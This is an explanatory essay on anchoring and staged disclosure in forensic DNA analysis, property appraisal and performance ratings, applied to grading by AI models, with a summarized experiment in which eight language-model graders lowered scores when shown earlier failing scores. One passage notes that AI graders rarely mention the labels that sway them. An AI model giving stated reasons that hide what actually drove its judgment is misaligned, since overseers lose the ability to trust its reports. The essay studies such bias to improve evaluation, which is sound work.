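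Supporters of staged disclosure accept that references and earlier scores can be good evidence, but they worry that once a grader has seen them, nobody can recover the judgment the grader would have made alone. They also think the order of information affects how people read it. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* describes a theory in which a cue, such as a speaker's credibility, can influence how people interpret an argument. This requires the argument to be ambiguous and the cue to come first, since people who get the cue afterwards have already interpreted the argument.

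### Sequential unmasking in DNA laboratories

Forensic scientists have worked out the most detailed procedures for judging first and disclosing later. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded, scarce or mixed with other people's, so the analyst must decide which faint signals are real alleles (genetic variants) and which alleles the test has missed. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile may accept a faint signal because it fits that profile, and assume that the test missed any of the suspect's alleles that don't appear in the results.

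Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a fixed order of work to prevent this:

1. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample alone, identifying the alleles, the number of contributors and the chance that the test missed something. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be present, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list.
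3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are in the relevant populations.
4. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks them against the list.

Analysts have to do the calculation before they see the suspects' profiles. If they could expand the list to fit a suspect, more people would match than the statistic implied, and the evidence would look stronger than it was. A separate case manager, who knows the details of the case, decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analysts.

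The biologist Jeffrey Wells objected to the proposal, arguing that nobody knew how common this bias was, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, objected that several of the studies cited as evidence of bias had tested students. Krane and colleagues responded by describing one of those studies, a 1984 experiment with 12 trained document examiners, four of whom had already qualified as experts in court. Four of the six who received biasing information wrongly concluded that the suspect had forged some checks. None of the six without that information did. But those six also compared the checks with handwriting from three people instead of one, which may have helped. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that examiners can make mistakes than that a particular order of work would prevent them.

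### Limits on changing an analysis

The 2008 procedure allowed analysts to revise their reading of the crime scene sample after seeing a suspect's profile, if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive, although several of them had helped write the original proposal. They argued that documenting a change makes bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. They also didn't want to forbid all changes, because seeing the reference can help an examiner notice a real oversight.

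Their version is called linear sequential unmasking because the examiner reasons only from the evidence to the suspect. Examiners also record how confident they are in their initial analysis. The laboratory then restricts later changes. It can cap the number of changes, allow additions but not deletions, or let examiners revise tentative judgments while sending any reversal of a confident one to another examiner for blind review.

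Recording confidence before seeing the reference also helps. Dror and colleagues suggest that if an examiner is unsure about much of a sample, several examiners should analyze it independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference.

### Choosing what comes first

Both procedures suit comparisons, such as matching fingerprints or handwriting. They offer less guidance to a pathologist, who may have no reference sample to hold back but has a body, a medical history and a police report. Dror and Kukucka therefore published an expanded version in 2021. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) explain that the expanded version covers any forensic field and aims to reduce random inconsistency as well as bias. In one study they cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different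 conclusion 10 percent of the time.

Examiners still start with the evidence itself. They or their laboratory then put everything else in order using three criteria, which *Operation makalu air crash* illustrates with the dental identification of dead bodies:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information pushes towards a conclusion. Less biasing information comes first, so an examiner shouldn't hear about a gap in the missing person's front teeth before looking at the body's.
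- **Objectivity** is how little the information's meaning depends on who interprets it. A photograph of the teeth comes before a dental chart.
- **Relevance** is how essential the information is to the task. Records of fillings and crowns come before a history of gum disease.

These criteria can conflict, because a reference sample is both essential and strongly biasing. Quigley-McBride and colleagues used published experiments to rate many kinds of information from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more biasing, more subjective and less relevant. The table gives four of their ratings. The last column adds an analogy with grading that is not part of their work.

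| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Nearest counterpart in grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 | Answer to grade |
| Suspect's sample, compared alone | 4 | 3 | 1 | Reference answer |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Prior score |
| Knowing that someone's case depends on the result | 5 | 1 | 5 | Statement about stakes |

The suspect's sample and the colleague's decision are equally biasing, but the examiner needs only the sample. The expanded procedure therefore delays showing the sample and excludes the decision. Both kinds of exposure occurred when FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a print from the Madrid train bombing. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the examiners compared his prints with the crime scene print side by side without first analyzing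 each alone, and the colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's later emphasis on a linear approach was partly a response to this error.

Forensic practice supports showing graders the reference answer only after they have made an initial judgment, but withholding earlier scores. Showing a grader the earlier score at the end is easier to defend if the developer wants the best single estimate of an answer's quality, but a grader who is meant to provide an independent check should never see it.

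### A grading protocol

The following protocol is an illustration of how a developer could adapt these procedures. The grading software acts as the case manager.

1. The grader reads the question, the answer and the rubric.
2. The grader records a score, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
3. The software reveals the reference answer.
4. The grader records a revised score and the reason for any change.
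5. The software reveals any prior score.
6. The grader records a final score and again explains any change.

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a $200,000 mortgage over 30 years at 6 percent interest. The AI system's answer is $1,000, with a clear explanation. The log might look like this:

| Newly revealed | Score | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | Low | Clear, and the figure looks plausible |
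| Reference answer: $1,199 | 2 | High | The answer covers the interest but doesn't repay the loan |
| Prior score: 3 | 3 | Medium | The earlier grader was more lenient |

An auditor can use a calculator to check the reason for the drop from 4 to 2. Nothing in the answer supports the rise to 3, so the auditor could ignore it and use the 2. If the grader had seen everything at the start, the log would contain only a 3, and the auditor couldn't have separated the correction from the unsupported increase.

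Duolingo, the language-learning company, used a related procedure to label sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled each sentence before anyone considered a language model's labels, partly to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case was still ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it. The project shows that the procedure is practical, but didn't test whether it improved the labels.

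### What an auditor can compute from the log

The log keeps every blind score, so the developer still has everything that full blinding would have provided. An auditor can use these scores to measure how correlated a panel's errors are, or combine them with an earlier reviewer's score using whatever weights are best.

The auditor can also estimate how much weight the grader gave the prior score:

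weight = (score after − score before) / (prior score − score before)

A grader who moves from 4 to 3.5 after seeing a prior score of 2 has moved 0.5 of the 2 points between them, which gives the prior score a weight of 0.25. A single ratio is crude on a five-point scale, so it's better to add up the movement towards the prior scores across many answers and divide by the total distance between those scores and the grader's initial scores. The auditor can then compare the result with the best weight for the two error variances.

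Some of this movement would happen even with nothing revealed. A first score that is too high by chance will tend to fall when the grader scores the answer again. The prior score will usually be lower than that first score too, so the grader will appear to follow it. To correct for this, the auditor needs the grader to score a random set of answers twice with nothing revealed in between.

If experts have scored some of the answers, the auditor can count how many changes moved a grade closer to the experts' score and how many moved it further away. Of these calculations, only this one shows whether the disclosure helped. Dror and colleagues also suggest counting changes by the grader's initial confidence. Confident graders should usually give a prior score less weight, so if they change their scores as often as unsure graders do, they may just be deferring to it.

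The written reasons deserve less trust than the scores, because AI graders rarely mention the labels that sway them. A reason is therefore useful mainly as a claim about the answer that someone else can check.

### The first judgment as an anchor

Recording a score first may just replace one anchor with another. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) draws on an account of bias in which people form beliefs as soon as they process information, then interpret later information in light of those beliefs. A grader who has committed to a 4 may therefore read the reference answer looking for reasons the answer still deserves a 4. Having to justify every change gives the grader another reason to keep the original score, and limits on revisions make this worse.

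In the earlier example, the grader's typical error was 0.8, the prior score's was 0.6, and the best weight for the prior score was 0.64. A grader who sticks too closely to their own first score and gives the prior score half that weight, 0.32, has a typical error of 0.58. That is worse than the best possible 0.48 but much better than the 0.8 that comes from ignoring the prior score. A grader who sees the prior score first and gives it a weight of 0.96 also has a typical error of 0.58, because missing the best weight by the same amount in either direction increases the error equally. Whether to show the score early or late therefore depends on which mistake is bigger in practice.

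When a reference answer is correct, a grader has less reason to compromise between it and their first score. In the mortgage example, a grader who lowered the score only from 4 to 3 would still be overrating a wrong answer. When the reference settles the question, as it does here, showing it from the start may well be better.

The DNA procedure suggests a way to reduce the problem. The analyst first records what is in the sample and what would count as a match, and only later decides whether the suspect matches. Under the grading protocol, the grader gives a verdict straight away. In a closer adaptation, the grader would first list the answer's main claims, mark the doubtful ones and write down what would raise or lower the score. They would then have less of a position to defend when they saw the reference.

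Staging also can't stop a grader from adding late information to the final judgment. Even if a prior score arrives too late to affect how the grader reads the answer, the grader can still move towards it. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, delaying irrelevant details didn't protect people's final judgments. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded procedure excludes irrelevant information instead of delaying it. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that forensic psychologists often have no clear rule for what is irrelevant. They agreed that other parts of the procedure, such as documenting changes, still need testing.

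### Time and fresh calls

Krane and colleagues wrote that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost". That is plausible for a DNA laboratory, which mostly does the same work in a different order. But a grader following the six-step protocol gives each answer three scores instead of one, so 10,000 answers need 30,000 judgments. A developer could save effort by grading most answers once, with the reference visible, and running the full protocol on a random 5 percent. That would take 11,000 judgments and still show how far references and prior scores move grades, but it would provide blind scores for only 500 answers.

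An AI grader's first score can also become an anchor, because a language model produces each reply from all the text in its context, including its own earlier replies. If the software reveals the reference in the same conversation, the first score is still in the context, much like the old scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues inserted into their prompts.

The developer can avoid this by making a fresh call, a new request containing none of the earlier text. One call grades the answer blind and another grades it with the reference, so neither contains the other's score. A person can't grade the same answer twice this way, because they can't make themselves forget their first judgment.

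With separate calls, however, no grader revises a score, so none explains why the two scores differ. The developer has to compare the two sets of reasons instead. The scores may also differ by chance, because a model can grade the same answer differently on different runs. The developer should therefore repeat each call several times and compare the averages. This takes more computing, but it lets the developer measure the reference's effect without the first score becoming an anchor.

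## What property and performance appraisals show

Property researchers measure how far a number moves an appraisal by comparing valuations of the same property by people who had different information. Some of these comparisons are experiments with invented prices. The most revealing one uses thousands of real homes, each valued by two appraisers, one after the other.

### Listing prices in Tucson

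The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes in detail the best-known experiment, which Northcraft and Neale (1987) ran in Tucson, Arizona. Dozens of estate agents each visited one of two houses for sale, officially appraised at $74,900 and $135,000. They had 20 minutes and a ten-page packet with the information agents normally use to value a house, such as recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the listing price, which was 11 to 12 percent below the official appraisal, 4 percent below, 4 percent above, or 11 to 12 percent above.

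The agents then gave four estimates. These are the means for the $135,000 house:

| Estimate | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
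| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

The mean appraisal rose by $14,550 as the listing price rose by $30,000 from its lowest to its highest level, which gives an anchoring index of 0.49. The index for the other three estimates is between 0.42 and 0.53. The cheaper house produced similar results.

The rise was uneven, though. Increasing the listing price by $10,000, from $119,900 to $129,900, raised the mean appraisal by $12,568. The next $20,000 added only $1,982, and the mean appraisal fell between the two middle prices. Someone who takes a weighted average of the anchor and their own estimate can't move further than the anchor does, so something else must have contributed to the first jump. It may have been chance, since the groups were small, with a few dozen agents spread over two houses and four prices. Or perhaps agents took the lowest price as a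 sign that something was wrong with the house.

Every agent saw a listing price, so we can't tell from these figures whether the low price lowered estimates or the high price raised them. The official appraisal is a rough substitute for an unanchored estimate, and all four mean appraisals were below it. The agents who saw the highest listing price came closest to it, so they were the most accurate group if the official appraisal was right.

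Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. *Anchoring and Adjustment* suggests that many didn't notice its influence, though some may not have wanted to admit using it.

Later experiments with professionals found anchoring indices of a similar size or larger. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, report 0.67 for estate agents and 0.86 for students. Judging by these figures, expertise reduces anchoring somewhat, but most of the effect remains.

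Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, surveyed 170 Polish property professionals, including valuers, brokers and academics. They first asked five experts to value a flat from a short description that gave no price. The answers averaged 217,000 złoty, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers then added a proposed price to the same description, either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty, which were six standard deviations below and above that average. The low-anchor group valued the flat at 195,882 złoty on average and the high-anchor group at 267,508, for an anchoring index of 0.46. The description deliberately left out the flat's location, so even experienced valuers had little information besides the proposed price.

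The correlation test in this survey can't show whether experience or education protects against anchoring. Kazak and colleagues found no significant correlation between either one and valuation errors, and took this as a sign that neither does. But they counted overestimates as positive errors and underestimates as negative ones, then pooled the high-anchor and low-anchor groups. If novices had followed the anchors closely, their positive errors in one group would have largely canceled out their negative errors in the other. To find out whether experience helps, the researchers would have to calculate the anchoring index separately for novices and veterans.

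### When an earlier valuation has little effect

The prior score that a grader might see is more like an earlier valuation by another expert than a listing price, which is what a seller hopes to get. The evidence that earlier valuations sway appraisers is more mixed than the evidence that listing prices do.

In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates on Appraisal Judgment*, Diaz (1997) asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant tract of industrial land, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's earlier estimate. Diaz expected strong anchoring. The valuations of appraisers who saw the estimate differed from the others' in the direction that anchoring predicts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The estimate may still have had an effect that was too small or too variable for the experiment to detect.

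The appraisers in that experiment were working in an area they knew. In *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, Diaz and Hansz (1997) repeated the experiment with appraisers who didn't know the area, and this time the anonymous estimate influenced them. In a later review, *Understanding the Behavioural Paradigm in Property Research*, Diaz and Hansz conclude that uncertainty about the market seems to trigger anchoring.

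A larger shift in unfamiliar areas isn't by itself evidence of bias, because a sensible appraiser would shift more there. Their own estimate is less reliable in a strange town, so they should give another expert's opinion more weight. If the two estimates have equal error variances, the best weight on the other expert's opinion is 0.5. If working in unfamiliar territory quadruples the variance of the appraiser's own estimate, the best weight rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

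It's also uncertain whether familiarity makes a difference. One experiment had a significant result and the other didn't, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. A Taiwanese study co-written by 葉 (Yeh) examined familiarity within a single experiment on appraisers and their assistants in Kaohsiung. The reference points shifted their valuations, and the size of the effect depended on how many years they had worked, but not on how well they knew the area.

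The type of number seems to matter too. Diaz and Hansz (2001), in *The use of reference points in valuation judgment*, compared several anchors among US commercial appraisers working outside their usual area. The agreed price in a pending sale of a comparable property had the most impact, followed by the agreed price for the property itself and then other experts' opinions. The review also describes an experiment by Cypher and Hansz in which expert appraisers disregarded a property's assessed value, the official figure used for taxes, while novices anchored strongly on it. Diaz and Hansz infer that a number sways experts only if it looks like proper evidence. This is reassuring, but it also makes anchoring harder to identify, because the numbers that sway experts most are also the most plausibly informative.

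Appraisers also anchor on their own earlier figures. According to the same review, Diaz and Wolverton (1998) found that appraisers who revalued a property adjusted their previous valuation too little for the new market evidence.

### The same homes with and without the contract price

Experiments like these don't show whether appraisers behave the same way in their ordinary work. Eriksen and colleagues examined this using homes that Fannie Mae owned after foreclosures. Fannie Mae hired a local appraiser to value each home before selling it. Once a buyer had agreed a price and applied for a mortgage, the lender ordered a second appraisal from an appraiser who knew the contract price. The researchers found 8,533 homes, appraised between 2012 and 2015, whose two appraisals were less than six months apart, with no alterations in between.

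The informed appraisals were 5.7 percent higher on average. Local house prices had risen a little in the meantime, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 4.2 percent. Also adjusting for differences in how the two appraisers had described the home reduced it to 3.1 percent. That last adjustment may remove part of the effect of knowing the price, because an appraiser who knows it may describe the home more favorably. The informed appraisers rated the homes' condition 0.3 points better on a six-point scale.

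The appraisals changed more than the averages show. Appraisers who knew the contract price valued the home at or above it in 92.7 percent of cases, compared with 44.7 percent for appraisers who didn't. Those who knew the price matched it exactly in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.0 percent for those who didn't.

Appraisers pick recent sales of similar homes, known as comparables. They adjust each sale price for differences from the home they're valuing, such as an extra bathroom, then decide how much weight to give each adjusted price. The table shows how the valuation compared with the contract price after each step.

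| Step | Mean gap from contract, price unknown | Mean gap from contract, price known | At or above contract, price unknown | At or above contract, price known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of comparables | +8.4% | +7.9% | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | +2.3% | +5.9% | 54% | 82% |
| Final appraisal after weighting | −1.0% | +4.0% | 45% | 93% |

Most of the comparables had sold for more than the contract price because foreclosed homes tend to be among the cheapest in their neighborhood. Appraisers who knew the contract price used fewer comparables than those who didn't (3.8 per home instead of 6.4), and their averages clustered more tightly around that price, but the average prices were similar in both groups. Most of the difference between the groups' mean appraisals came from the adjustments. Appraisers who didn't know the contract price lowered the comparables' prices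 by about six percentage points, while those who knew it lowered them by only two.

Weighting was the biggest factor in getting appraisals up to the contract price. When a simple average of the adjusted prices was below the contract price, appraisers who knew that price nearly always gave the higher adjusted prices more weight, but they rarely did so when the average was already high enough. Appraisers who didn't know the contract price showed no such change at that price.

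Appraisers have a lot of room for interpretation, even without a contract price to influence them. The two appraisers agreed on the same building's quality only 60.1 percent of the time and on its condition only 55.9 percent of the time, and the disagreements went in both directions. In 8.7 percent of cases they reported different numbers of bedrooms. When appraisers disagree this often about basic facts, one can reach a higher figure without lying, through a series of choices that each look defensible.

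Foreclosures are unusual sales, so Eriksen and colleagues also looked at about 3.75 million appraisals for home purchases in general. These appraisers knew the contract price, and 92.4 percent of their valuations were at or above it, almost exactly the same share as for the foreclosed homes.

### Anchoring or incentives?

The two appraisals had different clients as well as different information about the contract price. Fannie Mae wanted to sell the home, and the lender wanted to make a loan. The uninformed appraisal also always came first, so any effect of the order would look like an effect of knowing the price. Wear and tear between the visits can't explain the results, because it would have lowered the later valuation. The first appraisal might also have influenced the contract price, since Fannie Mae used it in marketing the home. If so, the uninformed appraisals were closer to the contract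 price than independent ones would have been.

Appraisers who knew the contract price seem to have treated it as a floor. The average appraisal went from 1.0 percent below the contract price, when appraisers didn't know it, to 4.0 percent above it, when they did. Even if the uninformed appraisals had kept up with the 1.6 percent average rise in local prices, they would have ended up within 1 percent of the contract price, so knowing the price moved the average appraisal further from it. The contract price is also evidence of what the home is worth, but if appraisers had used it only as evidence, their appraisals should have moved closer to it from both sides. Ordinary anchoring can't easily explain the result either, because an anchor should pull high estimates down as well as low ones up.

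That pattern makes sense if low appraisals cause trouble. A valuation at or above the contract price lets the sale proceed, but a lower one can reopen the negotiations, end the sale or force the buyer to find a larger deposit. *A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals* cites a 1997 survey in which appraisers reported constant client pressure and a tendency to give in to it, especially with important clients. It also cites a 1999 study that found some clients threatened to withhold fees or future work.

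US regulators have tried to remove this pressure. A code of conduct that took effect in 2009 barred lenders from influencing appraisals and required them to separate lending from appraising. In Fannie Mae's loan records, the share of homes appraised at or above the purchase price fell from 98 percent in 2007 to 94 percent in 2009, then rose to 96 percent by 2015. These figures do not establish that seeing the price was the main cause of high appraisals, because the code left subtler incentives in place, such as the wish to stay on good terms with people an appraiser deals with often.

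Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, found signs of that in 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017. When equal weights would have put a home below its contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to reach that price in more than 69 percent of cases. Comparisons of valuations by the same appraiser showed that appraisers were most likely to do this when working with the lenders, loan officers and estate agents they dealt with most often. Appraisers always see the contract price in these cases, so seeing it can't explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners. A more innocent explanation is that a familiar agent might pass on useful information about a home, but it's not clear why that information would so often be just enough to reach the contract price.

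Mortgage rules provide another test. Borrowing becomes more expensive when the loan exceeds certain percentages of the home's value, mainly 80, 90 and 95. A slightly low appraisal pushes a buyer who is borrowing exactly 80 percent over the threshold, while a buyer who needs only 77 percent has some room. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) examined 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015. Appraisals were below the contract price for 4.8 percent of applications at the three main thresholds and for 8.8 percent of those not at a threshold. Seeing the contract price would not by itself explain this gap.

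Buyers at the thresholds have less cash and may bid less for homes, which would also mean fewer low appraisals. Calem and colleagues found some evidence of this using a computer model's estimates of home values. Roughly half of all buyers paid more than the estimate, and among those borrowing more than 80 percent, the share was only 2.7 percentage points lower at the thresholds. The share of low appraisals was lower by almost half, at 4.8 percent instead of 9.1 percent, so cautious bidding probably explains only a small part of the difference.

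The number itself can still have an effect. The appraisers in Diaz and Hansz's experiments had no client to please and no fee at risk, yet many of them moved towards the reference points. The 2007 review combines the two causes, suggesting that appraisers may worry about clients so routinely that meeting expectations becomes a habit, which they then bring into an experiment where nobody expects anything of them. Hansz (2004), in *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment*, gave American appraisers identical valuation problems but told some that a mortgage was pending. The two groups produced significantly different values.

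The repeat-appraisal study is strong evidence that appraisers behave differently when they know the contract price, but it doesn't show how much of the 4.2 percent gap is due to anchoring. The gap also reflects appraisers treating the price as evidence of the property's value and wanting to avoid trouble.

### Why confirming appraisals lose information

Whatever the cause, an appraisal that just repeats the contract price gives the lender very little information. Calem and colleagues call this information loss and explain it with a simple model.

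Suppose an appraiser privately thinks a home is worth *a*, which is less than the contract price *v*. The appraiser has to choose a figure *x* to report. Reporting less than *v* might end the sale, at a cost of *b* for every dollar of shortfall. Reporting more than *a* makes the loan riskier than it looks, and that cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. The total cost is

b(v − x) + d(x − a)²

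where *d* says how serious exaggeration is. Setting the slope with respect to *x* to zero gives −b + 2d(x − a) = 0, so the cheapest report is

x = a + b/2d

The appraiser adds a fixed markup of b/2d to the honest estimate but stops at the contract price, because going higher gains nothing. If the honest estimate is at or above the contract price, the appraiser reports the estimate unchanged.

Calem and colleagues work with logarithms of prices, but dollars make the result easier to see. Take a contract price of $300,000 and a markup of $12,000:

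| Honest estimate | Reported value |
|---|---|
| $280,000 | $292,000 |
| $290,000 | $300,000 |
| $295,000 | $300,000 |
| $299,000 | $300,000 |
| $310,000 | $310,000 |

A lender who knew about the markup could correct the first row by subtracting $12,000, because a bias that is always the same size doesn't destroy information. The three middle rows lose information because different estimates all lead to the same report. A lender who sees $300,000 can't tell whether the appraiser thought the home was fairly priced or overpriced by $10,000, and no correction can recover that information.

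Real appraisals bunch in this way. In the 1.3 million applications, 29.5 percent of appraisals equaled the contract price exactly. Unbiased errors would fall about equally on both sides of that price, but another 25.6 percent of appraisals were above it by no more than 1 percent, and only 0.7 percent were below it by the same margin.

If these reports have lost information, they should be worse at predicting which borrowers get into difficulty. Calem and colleagues checked this with a separate set of 900,000 mortgages from 2003 to 2009. When the appraisal was above the sale price, a higher appraisal was associated with a lower risk of default. When it was at or below the price, the size of the appraisal did not predict default. The computer model's estimates predicted default in both groups. Loans with an appraisal exactly equal to the sale price also had a default rate about 0.75 percentage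 points higher than similar loans, a substantial difference given the overall rate of 4.5 percent. These data cover only completed sales, so they leave out buyers who walked away after a low appraisal and can't show how many defaults low appraisals prevented.

Buyers also lose when an appraiser rounds up to the contract price, because a low appraisal would give them a reason to ask for a better one. Fout and Yao (2016), as Calem and colleagues report, found that a low appraisal raised the chance of a lower renegotiated price from 8 to 51 percent.

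Eriksen and colleagues would fix this by hiding the contract price from appraisers, so that they can't aim at it. Calem and colleagues would consider leaving the price visible but having lenders base the loan percentage on it alone and treat the appraisal as separate information about risk. A low appraisal would then no longer automatically push a borrower over a threshold, so appraisers would have less reason to avoid one.

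Hiding the price addresses both anchoring and deliberate target-hitting, but it conflicts with appraisers' duty to analyze the contract and leaves their incentives unchanged. An appraiser who knows that a sale is pending can still aim high to be safe. Changing the lending rule would remove much of the reason to confirm the price, but appraisers would still see the number and could anchor on it. The two reforms are compatible, and the evidence that both anchoring and deliberate target-hitting occur is a good argument for combining them.

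Both groups of researchers also suggest letting appraisers report a range. This would be more honest when the evidence doesn't support an exact figure, though an appraiser could still hide a low estimate by stretching the range to include the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues further propose requiring appraisers to weight high and low comparables symmetrically, and defining quality and condition more clearly, with pictures, so that different appraisers rate the same home more consistently.

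### Rating people's work

In performance appraisals, a manager may see an employee's self-rating or last year's rating before choosing this year's. Both can be useful, since employees know about work their manager never saw, and someone who did well last year will often do well again. But both are also numbers on the scale the manager is about to use, so they can anchor the new rating.

Self-ratings might be anchored too. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes research by Cervone and Peake (1986), who found that arbitrary anchors can influence people's predictions of how well they will perform on problem-solving tasks. A prediction isn't a self-rating, but if the two are similarly easy to sway, the ratings of a manager who relies on self-ratings will reflect the employees' anchors as well as their knowledge.

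In the same research, the shifted estimates then affected how long people persisted at the tasks. This suggests that a performance rating, unlike a house price estimate, could change what it measures. A mistakenly low rating could discourage an employee, who then performs worse, making the old rating look accurate to next year's manager. Checking ratings against later performance wouldn't reveal the mistake. A company would learn more by hiding self-ratings or old ratings from a randomly chosen half of its managers and comparing the two groups' ratings.

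The property studies don't show how large the difference would be. A manager has watched the employee for months, while the agents in Tucson had 20 minutes in the house, and managers have their own reasons for being generous or harsh.

### What carries over to AI grading

The incentives mostly don't apply to AI graders, which earn no fee, have no regular clients and lose nothing when a draft fails. The finding that 93 percent of informed appraisals reach the contract price is therefore no guide to how often AI graders will confirm an earlier score. It may be a better guide to human graders if their employer expects them to agree with earlier reviewers or makes them justify any disagreement in writing.

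A grading pipeline can have thresholds like the mortgage ones. If every draft that scores below 4 goes back for another round of revision, a human reviewer with a deadline will notice that a 3.9 creates more work than a 4.0. An AI grader has no deadline, but it might still respond to a pass mark in its prompt. The developer can test this by moving the mark and checking whether the scores change with it.

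The way the contract price influenced appraisals is more directly relevant, because grading also involves choosing evidence, deciding how serious each problem is and weighing it all up. An anchor could influence any of these steps. A grader who has seen a prior score of 2 might pick out more faults, or find the same faults and judge them more harshly. A developer who asks only for a final score can't tell which happened. Asking for a list of faults, a severity for each and then a score would show where graders who saw the prior score differ from those who didn't. The disagreements over condition and quality are a warning, because an anchor can affect scores more when the rubric is vague.

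Developers can also look for bunching, but they need a blind comparison. An exact match between two house valuations is rare, so 19.2 percent stands out against 3.0 percent. On a five-point scale, two graders will often agree by chance or because both are right. If informed grades match the prior score 60 percent of the time, that figure means little without the rate for blind grades, which might be 40 percent. The direction of the changes is also worth checking. If graders raise scores to meet a high prior score but don't lower them to meet a low one, they are treating the prior score as a floor, which an average shift could hide.

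Confounds are much easier to avoid in AI grading than in property research. Eriksen and colleagues studied 8,533 real homes, whose contract prices could not be assigned at random, and had to compare different appraisers, with different clients, in a fixed order. A developer can avoid these differences by making fresh calls to one model, with and without the prior score, and can assign the prior scores at random.

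The studies of unfamiliar areas suggest testing specialist questions first. If graders rely more on other opinions when they're unsure, a prior score should have the most influence on questions they can barely assess. A test that uses only answers that are easy to grade could miss this effect. But graders *should* rely more on good evidence when they know less, so the developer also has to check whether the grades are accurate. This is much easier for mathematics or code, where the developer can often establish whether an answer is right, than for houses, whose true value nobody observes.

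## Whether earlier scores pull an AI grader's score

Kapetanovic and colleagues had AI graders score the same answers many times in fresh calls, changing only what the prompt included about earlier evaluations. This experiment isn't possible with appraisers, and its results are the most direct evidence on whether an earlier score pulls a later one.

### Twenty texts and 192,000 grades

The researchers prepared 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each, with instructions to be competent but not exceptional, and the researchers replaced any answer that turned out excellent or poor. Eight other models then graded these fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

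- The prompt contained no metadata.
- The prompt said that the answer was a revision.
- The prompt said that the answer was a revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below the pass mark.

Each model graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

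| Grader | Released | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2025 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2024 | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −0.009 | +4.2 |

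The 95 percent interval for the change in score is entirely below zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though only just for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The two increases in pass rate are small enough to be chance. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, so the metadata must have affected its grades on some texts far more than on others. Bigger models weren't reliably more resistant. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle one least.

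How far a model's pass rate falls depends on how many of its scores started just above 4. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by less than a tenth of a point and Llama-3.2-3B's by a quarter of a point, yet the number of failed answers rose more for Gemma-2-9B.

These failures would add rounds of revision in a pipeline that sends weak drafts back. Suppose 60 percent of revised drafts would pass if GPT-4.1 graded them blind. With the old scores in the prompt, a drop of 14.4 points would mean only 45.6 percent pass. If those rates held in every round, a draft would need 2.2 rounds on average with the old scores and 1.7 without them, even though the drafts were no worse.

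The average shift also varied by type of task: −0.05 for code review, −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summarization and −0.34 for factual questions. Being able to check code doesn't readily explain its smaller shift, because a grader can also check facts, and scores for factual answers shifted most. Each category had only five texts, so the difference may be due as much to the particular texts as to anything about code.

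The shift was about the same at all four temperatures, between −0.21 and −0.27, so it doesn't depend on how randomly the models chose their words. Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and text with a blind score between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was −0.23, so the shift isn't just a result of good answers having more room to fall than to rise.

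### Wrong labels in a compliance system

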